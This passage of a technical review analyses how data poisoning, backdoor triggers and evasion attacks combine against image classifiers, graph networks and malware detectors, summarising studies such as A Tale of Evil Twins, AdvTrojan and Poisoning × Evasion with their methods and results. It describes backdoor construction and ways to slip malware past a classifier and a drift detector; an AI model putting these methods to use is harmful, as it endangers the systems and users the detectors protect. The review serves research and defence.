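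Suppose a poisoner moves every feature in the training data 0.2 towards the correct label. The weak features then average $0.3y$. Adversarial training subtracts 0.2, leaving $0.1y$, which is their average in ordinary training on clean data. The classifier therefore learns to rely on the weak features again. It does slightly better on unaltered inputs than it would have without the poison, but it fails almost every time under evasion. A defence budget of 0.3 would restore the protection here, and Tao and colleagues prove that doubling the original budget is enough for any data.

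Their experiments showed the same pattern. They changed every CIFAR-10 training image by up to 8/255 per pixel and gave the defender an equal perturbation budget. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, but accuracy under PGD attack fell from 50.6% to 37.6%. A defender who checked only ordinary accuracy would have concluded that the new data had improved the classifier. The results were similar on three other datasets. But when only 20% of the images were poisoned, accuracy under PGD attack was 50.6%, the same as with no poisoning.

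Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, did far more damage with much larger changes of up to 32/255 per pixel. Adversarial training discards brittle features, so they built their poison from features that survive it, taken from an adversarially trained surrogate model. Giving every image in a class features of the same wrong class lowered accuracy under evasion from about 50% to between 30% and 35%, but choosing a random class for each image had little effect. When they kept retraining the surrogate on the poison as they developed it, accuracy under evasion fell to 0.57%.

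That poison was far from silent, because accuracy on ordinary images fell from 85.1% to 56.5%. Comparing the attacks shows how different their effects were:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered images, before and after poisoning | Accuracy under evasion, before and after poisoning | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, ordinary training, FGSM | 89% → 75% | 65% → 14% | 37 points |
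| Tao and colleagues, adversarial training, PGD | 82.2% → 88.1% | 50.6% → 37.6% | 19 points |
| Wang and colleagues, adversarial training, PGD | 85.1% → 56.5% | 51.7% → 0.6% | 23 points |

The networks, budgets and evasion methods differ between experiments, so the table can't be used to rank the attacks. It does show that the total damage from poisoning can differ from its interaction with evasion. Wang and colleagues' poison added 51 points to the error rate under evasion, but 29 of those also appeared on unaltered images and so aren't part of the interaction. Tao and colleagues' poison added only 13 points under evasion, but the interaction is larger than 13 points because the poison lowered the error rate on unaltered images. In all three experiments, the attacker who combined poisoning and evasion had a full budget for each.

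An attacker who cares about a single input may need to alter much less data. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that changes a small share of the training images in one class. The attacker chooses the changes by gradient matching, so that training on the poisoned images moves the network's parameters in the same direction as training on the target input with a false label would. If the defender uses adversarial training, the match must still hold after the defender perturbs the images, so the attacker prepares the poison on a surrogate network that has also been adversarially trained.

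They argue that the poison can make the network misclassify the unaltered target only if the poisoner's budget per image is larger than the defender's. But if the poisoner has any budget above zero, the poison may make the network misclassify some altered version of the target within the defender's budget. If this is right, poison too weak to cause an error by itself can still help an evader. The argument gives a condition under which the attack could work but doesn't establish how often it will.

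### Evasive images as poison

Fowl and colleagues used evasive images as poison, keeping their original labels. Training on these images lowered a network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images from 94.56% to 6.25%, while random noise of the same size lowered it only to 90.52%. The poisoned network classified 99.99% of its training images correctly but only about 6% of their clean originals, so it misclassified clean images much as a normally trained network misclassifies evasive ones.

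If the attacker had altered images of dogs so that a surrogate classified them as cats, a new network trained on those images with the label "dog" later classified real cats as dogs. Relabelling the altered images with the surrogate's predictions raised accuracy to 75.69%. To check whether the surrogate's labels alone could explain this improvement, Fowl and colleagues trained a network on photographs of house numbers labelled with the surrogate's predictions, but it did not reach comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10. So the improvement seems to have come from real but brittle features in the evasive images.

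Separately trained networks apparently learn many of the same brittle features. This would explain why an attacker can prepare an evasion or poisoning attack on a surrogate and expect it to work on another network. It may also explain why mislabelled evasive malware barely affected F1 in Košťál and Jureček's experiment. Evasive malware labelled "harmless" has features that the classifier already associates with harmless files, so training on it need not make the classifier worse at classifying ordinary files.

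Poison that lowers ordinary accuracy doesn't necessarily help an evader, though. When Tao and colleagues tried Fowl and colleagues' poison on a network with adversarial training, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.8 points but accuracy under PGD by only 0.7, an interaction of about −4 points. With ordinary training, this evasion budget is too large to show whether the poison helps, because PGD fooled the network on every test image even when the training data was clean.

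Poisoning can also make some evasion harder. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes an attack that slightly alters images from one class, such as dogs, so that they resemble a particular fish to the network, but keeps their label, "dog". Training on these images makes the network misclassify that fish as a dog. It also works like adversarial training, because the network learns that dogs disguised as the fish are still dogs. This makes it harder to pass off a dog as the fish, although an attacker who wants the fish misclassified no longer has to alter it.

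The share of the data that is poisoned also matters. When a fifth of CIFAR-10 was clean and the rest was Fowl and colleagues' poison, accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 87.9% from training on the clean fifth alone, so adding the poison made little difference. The poison worked much better when it was concentrated in one domain. In a face recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect, and accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. An attacker with little data might therefore do best by targeting a small domain, although this test measured ordinary recognition rather than evasion.

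### Collusion and rare training examples

Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2024. In their June 2026 survey, Duddu and colleagues place it in a broader account of how one attack can help another. They call it train-test collusion when a poisoner makes a later attack on the finished model more effective, and test-time collusion when one attack on the finished model yields knowledge that another can use. For example, someone searching for an evasive input may send a model many queries and discard most of the answers. Another attacker could buy those answers and use them to train a copy of the model. A good copy can then serve as a surrogate for developing evasive inputs.

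Duddu and colleagues predict that poisoning and evasion can reinforce each other, because poison adds unusual examples to the training data and lengthens the "tail" of its distribution. Models learn the rare classes in the tail less well, and other researchers have found that evasion attacks succeed more easily on inputs from those classes.

This may describe some attacks, but it fits the experiments above poorly. Tao and colleagues' poison altered every image and made the classes easier to tell apart, so rare examples are unlikely to explain the effect. In Mehra and colleagues' one-feature example, shifting the average of one class is enough, without any rare examples. Margins explain both results more directly. Duddu and colleagues left distance to the decision boundary out of their list of factors because they thought it had not been explored enough.

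The survey cites three earlier works for the link from poisoning to evasion. One, by Fowl and colleagues, measured ordinary accuracy. In another, *A Tale of Evil Twins*, the attacker optimises the input and the model together. Duddu and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic based on correlations and do not claim that it identifies causes.

They also ran five new tests of combinations that they could not find in earlier work, but none measured evasion. Four tested whether one attack on a finished model helps another to extract private information. The fifth tested whether a backdoor makes a model easier to copy, but the backdoor generally made copying harder. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the copy made with the most resources agreed with the original model on 67% of test images without poison and on 40% at the lowest dose. The poison was far from stealthy, because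 it also nearly halved the original model's accuracy. Still, the result suggests that poison that shrinks the margins may also make it harder for an evader who cannot see inside the victim's model to build a surrogate good enough to exploit them.

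## Attacks that optimise the input and the model together

An attacker who controls both the training and the input can choose each to suit the other, instead of poisoning the model first and leaving an evader to exploit it. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Ren Pang and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic study of such attacks. (A different Pang led the work on models that update on every batch.) Its joint attack got the same results as evasion or poisoning alone with much smaller changes to the input and the model. But the attacker needed full access to the model and had to pick the target in advance, and the two changes may have done little more than move the classifier's output towards the same target.

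### One objective with three parts

Suppose an attacker wants a model with parameters $\theta$ to give an input $x$ a particular wrong class. Ren Pang and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{x,\,\theta} \; \ell(x;\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_f(x) + \nu\,\ell_s(\theta)$$

The first term is small when the attack succeeds. In the experiments, success is measured by the model's confidence that the altered input belongs to the attacker's target class. The second term is the change to the input, measured by the largest change to any pixel. The third is collateral change, the share of other inputs that the poisoned model classifies differently from the original model. The weights $\lambda$ and $\nu$ express how much the attacker wants to avoid each kind of change.

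The attack is ordinary evasion if the attacker can change only the input, and targeted poisoning if they can change only the model. If the attacker must make the same change to every input, the attack is a backdoor. The attacker has to change at least one of the input and the model to succeed, because the original model classifies the original input correctly.

The best input and the best model depend on each other, so the attack alternates between optimising them. It first holds the model fixed and alters the image in small steps along the gradient. Then it holds the image fixed and retrains the model on the original data plus many copies of the altered image, labelled with the attacker's target class. It repeats these steps, altering the image to suit each new model, usually for fewer than 20 rounds.

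The attack can update the model without predicting how the image will change next. Once the image is the best one for the current model, a small change to the model affects the best achievable loss exactly as it affects the loss on that image. Ren Pang and colleagues use this to prove that each model update goes in a useful direction, though the proof doesn't guarantee that the attack finds the best possible pair of image and model.

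### Leverage and amplification

They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, images of skin lesions in seven disease categories, and images of 43 types of traffic signs. For each dataset, they attacked 1,000 test images, each with a randomly chosen target class, and measured collateral change on the remaining test images.

They measure the input change as a fraction of the change that evasion alone needs to reach a confidence of 0.9, and the collateral change as a fraction of what poisoning alone causes in reaching that confidence. On traffic signs, accepting an input change of 0.05 cut the collateral change by more than 0.48. On CIFAR-10, accepting a collateral change of 0.1 cut the input change by 0.37.

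Ren Pang and colleagues call this the leverage effect and measure it by dividing the saving by the cost:

$$\phi = \frac{1 - \text{collateral cost}}{\text{input cost}}$$

For the traffic signs, $\phi$ is about 0.48/0.05 = 9.6. It is above 1 whenever the fractions of the two budgets that the joint attack uses add up to less than 1, which is the same as a combination index below 1. The index is about 0.05 + 0.52 = 0.57 for the traffic signs and 0.63 + 0.1 = 0.73 for CIFAR-10. So the joint attack was more efficient, and not just because the attacker had two full budgets.

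On traffic signs, though, poisoning alone lowered accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points, so halving that loss made a difference of about 0.13 points, which hardly any defender would notice. The reduction could matter more on the ImageNet subset, where poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 3.83 points.

The amplification effect is the gain in confidence when both costs are fixed. The earlier skin-lesion results (about 0.25 for evasion, 0.4 for poisoning and more than 0.8 for both) come from an input cost and a collateral cost of 0.2 each. On the log-odds scale, the gain looks less impressive. The clean model classified 88% of these images correctly, so its average confidence in a randomly chosen wrong class was probably about 2%, or odds of 1/49. The expected odds under both attacks are then

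$$\frac{1/3 \times 2/3}{1/49} \approx 10.9$$

which is a confidence of about 92%. This is only a rough estimate, because averages over many images don't combine as neatly as single scores. Still, two attacks that merely pushed the score in the same direction could have produced the whole amplification effect.

After the researchers tried to repair the poisoned skin-lesion models with adversarial training, ordinary evasion succeeded less than 40% of the time. Inputs from the joint attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time, even though the limit on how much they could be changed was 30 times smaller.

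### Why a small change to the input saves so much

*A Tale of Evil Twins* explains the leverage effect with geometry. Suppose the target is at a distance $h$ from a flat decision boundary. Evasion alone has to move the target the whole distance. Poisoning alone has to make the boundary bulge out to the target, and since the boundary can bend only so sharply, the bulge also takes in other inputs. The paper treats the bulge as a cap of height $h$ cut from a sphere with the smallest radius $r$ that the model's flexibility allows. If inputs are equally dense throughout the cap, the collateral change is proportional to the cap's volume.

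To see how the volume depends on the height, cut the cap into thin slices parallel to the flat boundary. A slice at depth $s$ below the tip has a radius of $\sqrt{2rs - s^2}$, which is close to $\sqrt{2rs}$ if the cap is shallow. In $d$ dimensions each slice extends in $d-1$ directions, so its volume is proportional to that radius raised to the power $d-1$. Adding up the slices gives

$$V \propto \int_0^h (2rs)^{\frac{d-1}{2}}\, ds \;\propto\; r^{\frac{d-1}{2}}\, h^{\frac{d+1}{2}}$$

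If the attacker first moves the input a fraction $z$ of the way to the boundary, the bulge only needs a height of $(1-z)h$. Compared with poisoning alone, the collateral change falls to

$$(1-z)^{\frac{d+1}{2}}$$

With 50 dimensions, moving the input 10% of the way cuts the collateral change by 93%, since $0.9^{25.5} \approx 0.07$ of it remains. With two dimensions, the same move cuts it by 15%, since $0.9^{1.5} \approx 0.85$ remains.

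| Dimensions | Cut in collateral change when the input moves 10% of the way | Leverage $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 15% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 |
| 50 | 93% | 9.3 |

Ren Pang and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the leverage is always above 1 when there is more than one dimension.

Measured by distance, however, the two attacks substitute for each other. The change to the input covers $zh$, and the shift in the boundary covers the remaining $(1-z)h$. Combining them helps the attacker because the collateral change from poisoning rises steeply with distance. In 50 dimensions, the last tenth of the distance accounts for 93% of that change. Unlike in Deferred Poisoning, the poisoning here does not make a given change to the input more effective.

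### How far the geometry holds

The bulge has to get narrower as it gets shorter, but it doesn't have to be part of a sphere. If it were a column of constant width, its volume would be proportional to its height, and moving the input 10% of the way would reduce the collateral change by only 10%. If it were a cone with a fixed slope, the reduction in 50 dimensions would be 99.5%. The simple formula also requires the cap to be shallow. If the bulge is a full half-sphere ($h = r$), the same 10% movement in 50 dimensions reduces the collateral change by about 52%.

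A very flexible model can bend its boundary sharply, which makes $r$ small. Poisoning alone then affects few other inputs, so the attacker has little collateral change left to reduce. This may be why poisoning alone lowered accuracy so little in the experiments.

Constant density is a reasonable assumption for a very small cap. If the target lies well inside its own class, inputs probably become more common from the boundary towards the target. Moving the target towards the boundary would then remove the densest part of the cap, and the attacker would benefit more than the formula predicts. If inputs are most common near the boundary instead, the attacker would benefit less than it predicts.

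The number of dimensions is harder to determine. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. With that many dimensions, the formula predicts that moving an image 1% of the way would remove almost all the collateral change, but the measured savings were far smaller. Fitting the formula to the measured results gives about 25 dimensions for traffic signs and about 4 for CIFAR-10. These fits are crude, but they suggest that the useful number is far below the number of pixels, perhaps because real images vary in relatively few ways. The 93% figure therefore illustrates the mechanism but shouldn't be used to predict the savings for a real classifier.

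A sphere is also the same in every direction, while real data vary more in some directions than in others. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in linear classifiers with about as many features as training examples. They found that the boundary is easiest to shift in the direction where the data vary least, because there is little evidence there to counteract the poison. A neural network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes behaved the same way. So an attacker can gain by choosing the right direction as well as by splitting the distance.

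The need for full access limits the attack more than the geometry does. The attacker has to know the model's parameters and retrain it on copies of the image they will later submit. Ren Pang and colleagues consider this realistic because many companies reuse models from untrusted sources. That is true for someone who supplies such a model, but not for a spammer who can only send messages to a filter.

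The experiments also compare the joint attack with evasion alone and poisoning alone, not with two separately prepared attacks on the same target, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from planning the attacks together. Two attackers who didn't coordinate would probably gain much less, because a bulge that covers almost no other inputs is of little use to an attacker with a different input. Its small coverage also makes it hard for a defender to notice.

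### Whether a backdoor counts as a combination

A backdoor needs both a poisoned model and a trigger in the input, so it seems a clear example of two attacks that work better together. Suppose a poisoned model gives the attacker's chosen answer on 95% of inputs with the trigger and 1% of inputs without it, while a clean model gives that answer on 1% of inputs with or without the trigger. The interaction is 95 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 94 percentage points, and no reasonable change of scale would remove it.

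But the attack's design almost guarantees this result. The trigger does nothing to a clean model, and the poison does nothing without the trigger, so neither is an attack on its own. The 94 points are evidence that the backdoor works, but not that someone who can already evade a classifier would gain by poisoning it too, which is the practical question about combining attacks.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) points out that a backdoor attacker, unlike an evader, can also choose any convenient pattern, such as a sticker. A backdoor of this kind is best seen as one attack in two steps.

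The two steps interact more deeply than the attacks on the spam filter, whose effects on the score added up. In the linear classifiers that Flynn and colleagues studied, the trigger changes the score by its strength at the time of use multiplied by the weight the classifier learned to give it, so the trigger has no effect if either is zero.

A stronger trigger in training doesn't always increase that weight. For one common loss function, Flynn and colleagues show that the weight is approximately proportional to

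$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger in the training data, in suitable units. Strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 give 0.40, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.24. A faint trigger leaves too little to learn from. A very strong one makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight is enough, and then a trigger of ordinary strength achieves little at the time of use. An attacker who can only use a small sticker on a real road sign would therefore be wrong to train with the strongest possible trigger.

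Optimising the trigger and the model together can make a backdoor attack much more successful. *A Tale of Evil Twins* applied its alternating method to an existing backdoor attack and raised the success rate on traffic signs by 39 percentage points for a trigger of one particular size and transparency. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a later benchmark with the same lead author, compared this method with other backdoors on ten ImageNet classes. With a 7 by 7 pixel trigger that was 80% transparent, the joint method succeeded 96.6% of the time, while six other attacks succeeded between 11% and 12% of the time, barely better than chance. With a smaller but fully opaque trigger, every attack succeeded at least 82% of the time, so joint optimisation mattered mainly when the trigger had to be faint.

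The close fit between trigger and model has drawbacks for the attacker. When someone reused a model poisoned on ImageNet for CIFAR-10 images, the jointly optimised backdoor worked only 14.3% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple fixed patch. One detector in *TrojanZoo* caught 99% of the inputs with jointly optimised triggers but only 7% of those with the simple patch. The attacker had not prepared for that detector.

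### Backdoors that overlap with evasion

Some triggers have an effect before any poisoning, so attacks that use them more fully combine evasion and poisoning. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) generates a different trigger for each image. These triggers fool a clean model some of the time and work better once the backdoor is in place, so it makes sense to ask how much the poisoning adds to the evasion attack.

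A similar idea can reduce the amount of poison needed. *TooBad* (2026) attacks diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. The attacker first searches for a trigger that already pushes the clean model slightly towards the image they want, then poisons the model. Training then has to change the model less, so the attacker needs less poison and about a tenth of the time to implant the backdoor. The same approach might work on classifiers, but these experiments don't test it.

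Evasion can also find a backdoor that somebody else planted. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that poisoning creates a region inside the network that many patterns besides the original trigger can reach. To find that region, they take the average difference between the network's internal values on images with and without the trigger as the "backdoor direction". They then alter clean images so that the network assigns them the target class and its internal values move along that direction.

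These alternative triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time, even after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. Ordinary targeted evasion, which does not use the backdoor direction, had comparable success. An evader might therefore benefit from a backdoor without knowing it exists.

The success rate alone doesn't prove that the evader was using the backdoor, because targeted evasion often works on clean models too. Abad and colleagues also measured how well the evasive changes lined up with the backdoor direction, and found that both methods could lead to the same region, which is better evidence. The most direct test is to measure whether the same images need smaller changes on a poisoned model than on a clean one. When He and colleagues did this for four backdoors, the required change was usually smaller, though not by much.

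At the opposite extreme, *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a backdoor that needs no change to the input. The poisoned model randomly switches off some of its neurons when it makes a prediction, and it gives the attacker's chosen answer when particular neurons happen to be off, so the attacker may have to submit the same input several times. This attack involves no evasion, which shows that not every backdoor attack combines poisoning with evasion.

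| Attack | Changed input on a clean model | Unchanged input on a poisoned model | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an arbitrary patch | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Usually succeeds |
| Two-phase triggers | Sometimes succeeds | Little effect intended | Succeeds more often |
| Joint attack in *A Tale of Evil Twins* | Partly succeeds | Partly succeeds | Succeeds at lower cost |
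| Triggerless backdoor | Not applicable | Succeeds when certain neurons are off | Not applicable |

### AdvTrojan

*A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2021) introduces an attack called AdvTrojan. The attacked classifier resists evasion like an adversarially trained one until a trigger appears in the image. The trigger alone doesn't cause a wrong answer, but it makes the classifier as easy to evade as an ordinary network.

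They explain this with brittle features, which an evader can easily reverse. The classifier normally ignores these features, but the trigger makes it use them again. In Tao and colleagues' statistical model, this would turn a classifier that is almost always right under evasion into one that is almost always wrong, with no visible effect on how it classifies unaltered inputs.

To install the switch, the attacker first trains an ordinary network, which is easy to evade. The attacker then adds the trigger to some images and labels them with that network's outputs. The victim's classifier learns to copy those outputs when the trigger is present, so it also copies the ordinary network's weaknesses. The rest of the training teaches it to resist evasion. The poisoned images made up 10% to 20% of the training data, far more than in many other backdoor attacks. Because each label is the ordinary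 network's full set of scores, the attacker also needs a victim who accepts such labels, or has to supply the trained model.

An attacker who has done this no longer needs access to the victim's classifier. The classifier now has the same weaknesses as the ordinary network, so the attacker can prepare altered images on a network of that kind and expect them to work. On all three datasets in the study, accuracy fell almost to zero when the attacker combined the trigger with even weak evasion, as long as it took more than one step.

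For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report these results:

| Images | Accuracy of the poisoned classifier |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.29% |
| With the trigger only | About the same |
| With an evasive change only | 39.82% |
| With both | 0.27% |

As a control, the evasive images without a working trigger carried the trigger pattern in a random place. On the poisoned classifier, the error rate was 99.7% with both the evasive change and a working trigger, 60.2% with the evasive change but no working trigger, and 10.7% with the trigger alone or with neither. The interaction is therefore 99.7 − 60.2 − 10.7 + 10.7, or about 40 percentage points of error. Because the trigger alone adds no errors, adding the effects, adding log-odds and multiplying error rates all predict an error rate of about 60% for the combination.

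Liu and colleagues say that the attack works "if and only if" both the trigger and the evasive change are present. This claim is too strong for CIFAR-10, where the evasive change alone made the classifier wrong 60% of the time. It is more accurate for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where evasion without the trigger had little effect.

Making the poisoned classifier give a particular wrong answer was harder than making it give any wrong answer. On MNIST, it gave the answer the attacker wanted 9.62% of the time when that answer was 0 and 71.79% when it was 8. The success rate was much higher on CIFAR-10, but still below 90%.

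The harm from the poison depends on which classifier the victim would otherwise have used. A clean classifier with adversarial training did about as well as the poisoned one on both unaltered and evasive images, so compared with that classifier, the combined attack adds about 40 points of error. Evasion alone already fools an undefended classifier, so compared with that one, the poison adds almost no error and makes evasion harder for anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

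## Combined attacks under a fixed budget, and cases where combining fails

An attacker who splits a fixed budget between evasion and poisoning can do less of each. In the main experiment on this question, the combination still beat the better single attack in 23 of 35 settings. But it lost to evasion alone in 11, and it clearly did more damage than the sum of the separate effects in only one. Combinations can also fail because the poison makes the attack easier to notice, or because retraining replaces the model the attacker used to prepare the evasion.

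### A budget of edge changes

Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann ran this experiment in *Poisoning × Evasion* by attacking graph neural networks, which classify each node of a graph using information from its neighbours. They used three graphs of scientific papers linked by citations: Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. Each network learned to sort papers by subject from 20 labelled papers per subject and was tested on 10% of the papers in the graph.

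The attacker had a budget of links to add or remove, equal to 5% of the links in the graph, and tried to cause as many errors on the test papers as possible. The evasion attack changed links after training, the poisoning attack changed them before training, and the combined attack spent half of the budget on each.

The combined attack came in two versions. In the sequential version, the attacker poisons the graph without planning for the evasion, then evades the resulting network. The poison can still help the evader by reducing some papers' margins. In the joint version, the attacker simulates the evasion at every step of preparing the poison:

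$$\max_{\hat{G}} \; L(\theta^{\star}, G^{\star}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(\hat{G}, \theta), \quad G^{\star} \in \arg\max_{\tilde{G}} L(\theta^{\star}, \tilde{G})$$

Here $\hat{G}$ is the poisoned graph, $\theta^{\star}$ are the parameters the victim learns from it, and $G^{\star}$ is the most damaging graph the evader can reach from $\hat{G}$ with the remaining budget. The attacker picks the poison that does the most damage after the evasion.

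The 35 settings cover five network designs, including one, RGCN, that is meant to resist attacks:

| Network | Combination beats both single attacks | Tie with evasion | Combination loses to evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPRGNN | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| APPNP | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| GAT | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| RGCN | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 1 | 11 |

The combination always did more damage than poisoning alone.

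These counts favour the combination slightly, because the main results include only the more damaging of its two versions in each setting. The paper also reports the versions separately for 27 of the settings. The more damaging version beat both single attacks in 17 of those, compared with 15 for the sequential version and 16 for the joint version, so the choice of version matters little.

That comparison also tests how much an attacker gains by planning the two attacks together, which *A Tale of Evil Twins* left open. The gain was small. The joint version did more damage in 15 settings, the sequential version in 7, and they were equal in 5, with many of the differences within one standard error. Simulating the evasion for more steps had no significant effect. Erdogan and colleagues suggest that the poisoner has trouble predicting the evasion because there are so many possible changes to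 the graph. A better planning method might therefore gain more.

### More or less than the sum

Since the study reports accuracy instead of errors, the interaction is the accuracy under evasion plus the accuracy under poisoning, minus the accuracy under both attacks and the accuracy under neither. These are five of the results:

| Network and graph | Test papers in the graph during training? | No attack | Evasion | Poisoning | Both | Interaction |
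|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP, Cora | No | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.37 | +0.12 |
| GCN, Cora | No | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| GAT, Cora | No | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| GCN, Cora | Yes | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.35 | −0.26 |
| GCN, PubMed | Yes | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.28 |

The top row is the best evidence in the study that the two attacks can do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. If the errors in the four measurements are independent, the interaction of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.03. The combined error rate was 63%, while the benchmarks for combined damage range from 50% (independent effects) to 57% (multiplied error rates). Picking the largest of 35 results exaggerates the effect somewhat. The interaction of 0.05 in the second row has a standard error of about 0.04, so it could easily be noise.

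These figures probably understate the interaction, though, because each single attack had the full 5% budget, while the combined attack had only 2.5% for each part. A proper comparison would measure each attack alone at 2.5%. Each would presumably do less damage than at 5%, which would lower the expected sum and raise the interaction. Some of the negative results might then turn positive.

The same calculation gives a positive figure in only five of the 35 settings, all of them among the eight in which the test papers joined the graph after training. In the other 27, where the test papers were already in the graph, the figure is always between −0.07 and −0.28.

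The study's definition of poisoning probably explains much of this difference. The links that the poisoner changes stay changed when the trained network classifies the test papers. If those papers are already in the graph during training, the poisoner can change their links too, so "poisoning alone" misleads the network both during training and in use. It therefore includes some evasion, and adding the effect of a separate evasion attack counts part of the damage twice. If the test papers are added after training, the poisoner cannot change their links, and poisoning alone does much less damage. On Cora, it lowered GCN's accuracy by 32 points when the test papers were present during training and by 7 points when they were not.

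On PubMed, the combined attack brought GCN's error rate close to the 100% maximum. Adding the separate effects predicts an error rate of 125%, so the interaction would have been −0.25 even if GCN had misclassified every paper. Adding the effects in log-odds is more informative here. This predicts an accuracy of 2.6%, close to the actual 3%, as one would expect if both attacks raise the error rate but don't interact.

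### When splitting the budget pays

In all 11 settings where the combined attack lowered accuracy less than evasion alone, evasion alone had lowered it at least 9 points more than poisoning alone. The clearest case is GAT on Cora, with test papers added after training. Evasion cut its accuracy from 0.77 to 0.21, while poisoning cut it only to 0.61. Splitting the budget evenly between the two attacks left accuracy at 0.35.

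A real attacker could choose how to split the budget, including putting all of it into evasion, so with good information the combination would never do worse than the better single attack. The 11 losses show that an equal split can be a mistake, not that every split would fail. But the attacker has to choose the split before the poison takes effect, and may not know which attack will work better.

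Beating both single attacks doesn't prove that the two help each other, either. Suppose two equally strong attacks don't interact, and each does damage proportional to $b^p$, where $b$ is its budget. Splitting the budget equally then does

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^p = 2^{1-p}$$

times as much damage as spending it all on one attack. If returns diminish, with $p = 1/2$, the split does 41% more damage. If the damage grows faster than the budget, with $p = 2$, it does half as much. An attacker with diminishing returns should spread the budget for the same reason that a farmer spreads fertiliser over two fields.

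The combination gained most on PubMed, where it beat both single attacks in all nine settings. With RGCN, evasion alone left accuracy at 0.43 and poisoning alone at 0.42, but the combination lowered it to 0.15. The gains were probably larger on PubMed because a poisoner there can affect many test papers at once. Only 60 of its 19,717 papers had labels for training, so the network depends on information spreading from those few papers through the citations, and poisoning can disrupt that flow.

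An evasion attacker has to spread the budget over the test papers. When Erdogan and colleagues enlarged the test set, evasion became considerably harder on all three graphs, while poisoning and the combined attack weakened less, especially on PubMed. With very few test papers, every attack could reduce accuracy to zero, so combining them added nothing. An attacker with many targets therefore has more reason to put part of the budget into poisoning.

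### Poisoning a classifier with a drift detector

Yang and colleagues, the team that tested malware classifiers together with drift detectors, compared the same limits on evasion with and without poisoning. Their attacker prepares one change that can be added to any malicious program, using a surrogate trained on 10% of the victim's data. The same change serves as the trigger in the attacker's backdoor, which relies on correctly labelled harmless programs. These are the shares of altered malware that the classifier accepted at the tightest limits, before considering the drift detector:

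| Data | Surrogate | Clean classifier | Poisoned classifier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | Ordinary classifier | 77.7% | 85.5% | +7.8 points |
| Windows programs | Large autoencoder | 79.1% | 82.1% | +3.0 points |
| Windows programs | Small autoencoder | 78.5% | 73.7% | −4.8 points |
| Android apps | Ordinary classifier | 72.1% | 87.8% | +15.7 points |
| Android apps | Small autoencoder | 72.2% | 87.3% | +15.1 points |

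An autoencoder is a network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs, as the drift detector CADE does.

Poisoning usually helped, and it helped most on the Android apps. At looser limits, evasion alone often succeeded more than 95% of the time, which left little room for improvement. But with the small autoencoder as a surrogate, poisoning made the attack on Windows programs less successful at all four limits tested. At the loosest limit, evasion succeeded 95.6% of the time on the clean classifier, 87.1% after the attacker added 100 poisoned programs, and 91.3% after 1,000. A drop this consistent is unlikely to be noise, and the study doesn't explain it.

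The study reports only two of the four measurements needed to calculate an interaction. It omits how often the clean and poisoned classifiers accept unaltered malware. If the backdoor did not affect unaltered inputs, as intended, these two rates would be about equal and would cancel, so the changes in the table would be the interactions. If the poison also let more unaltered malware through, the interactions would be smaller.

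To succeed overall, the malware also has to escape the drift detector. Suppose poisoning raises the share of malware that passes the classifier from 78% to 86%, but lowers the share of that malware that escapes the detector from 90% to 70%. The overall success rate then falls from about 70% to 60%, even though more malware passes the classifier.

Poison can have this effect on CADE by crowding the area around the centre of the harmless class. In a version that compresses each Windows program into 8 numbers, increasing the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 raised the average distance of the attacker's malware from that centre from 1.15 to 2.33. In a version with 128 numbers, which has more room, the distance fell from 0.63 to 0.59. On Android apps, the distance grew even with 128 numbers.

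In those tests, the attacker prepared the changes by moving malware towards the centre of the harmless class, where the crowding occurs. When the attacker instead aimed only to fool an ordinary classifier, adding more poisoned Android apps slightly reduced the malware's distance from the centre in the smaller version of CADE, from 1.03 to 0.87. So moving malware towards the centre, which looks better suited to evading a drift detector, can work worse than targeting an ordinary classifier when the attacker also uses poisoning.

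Larger evasive changes can also make an attack easier for CADE to detect. On Android apps, the attacker first chose from the 200 features that best separated malware from harmless apps. Raising the number of added features from 50 to 100 made the attack less successful overall with two of the three surrogates. Success rose again when the attacker could add 200 features chosen from the best 1,000. The choice of features therefore mattered as well as their number, and an attacker who uses most of a budget on larger changes may be easier to detect.

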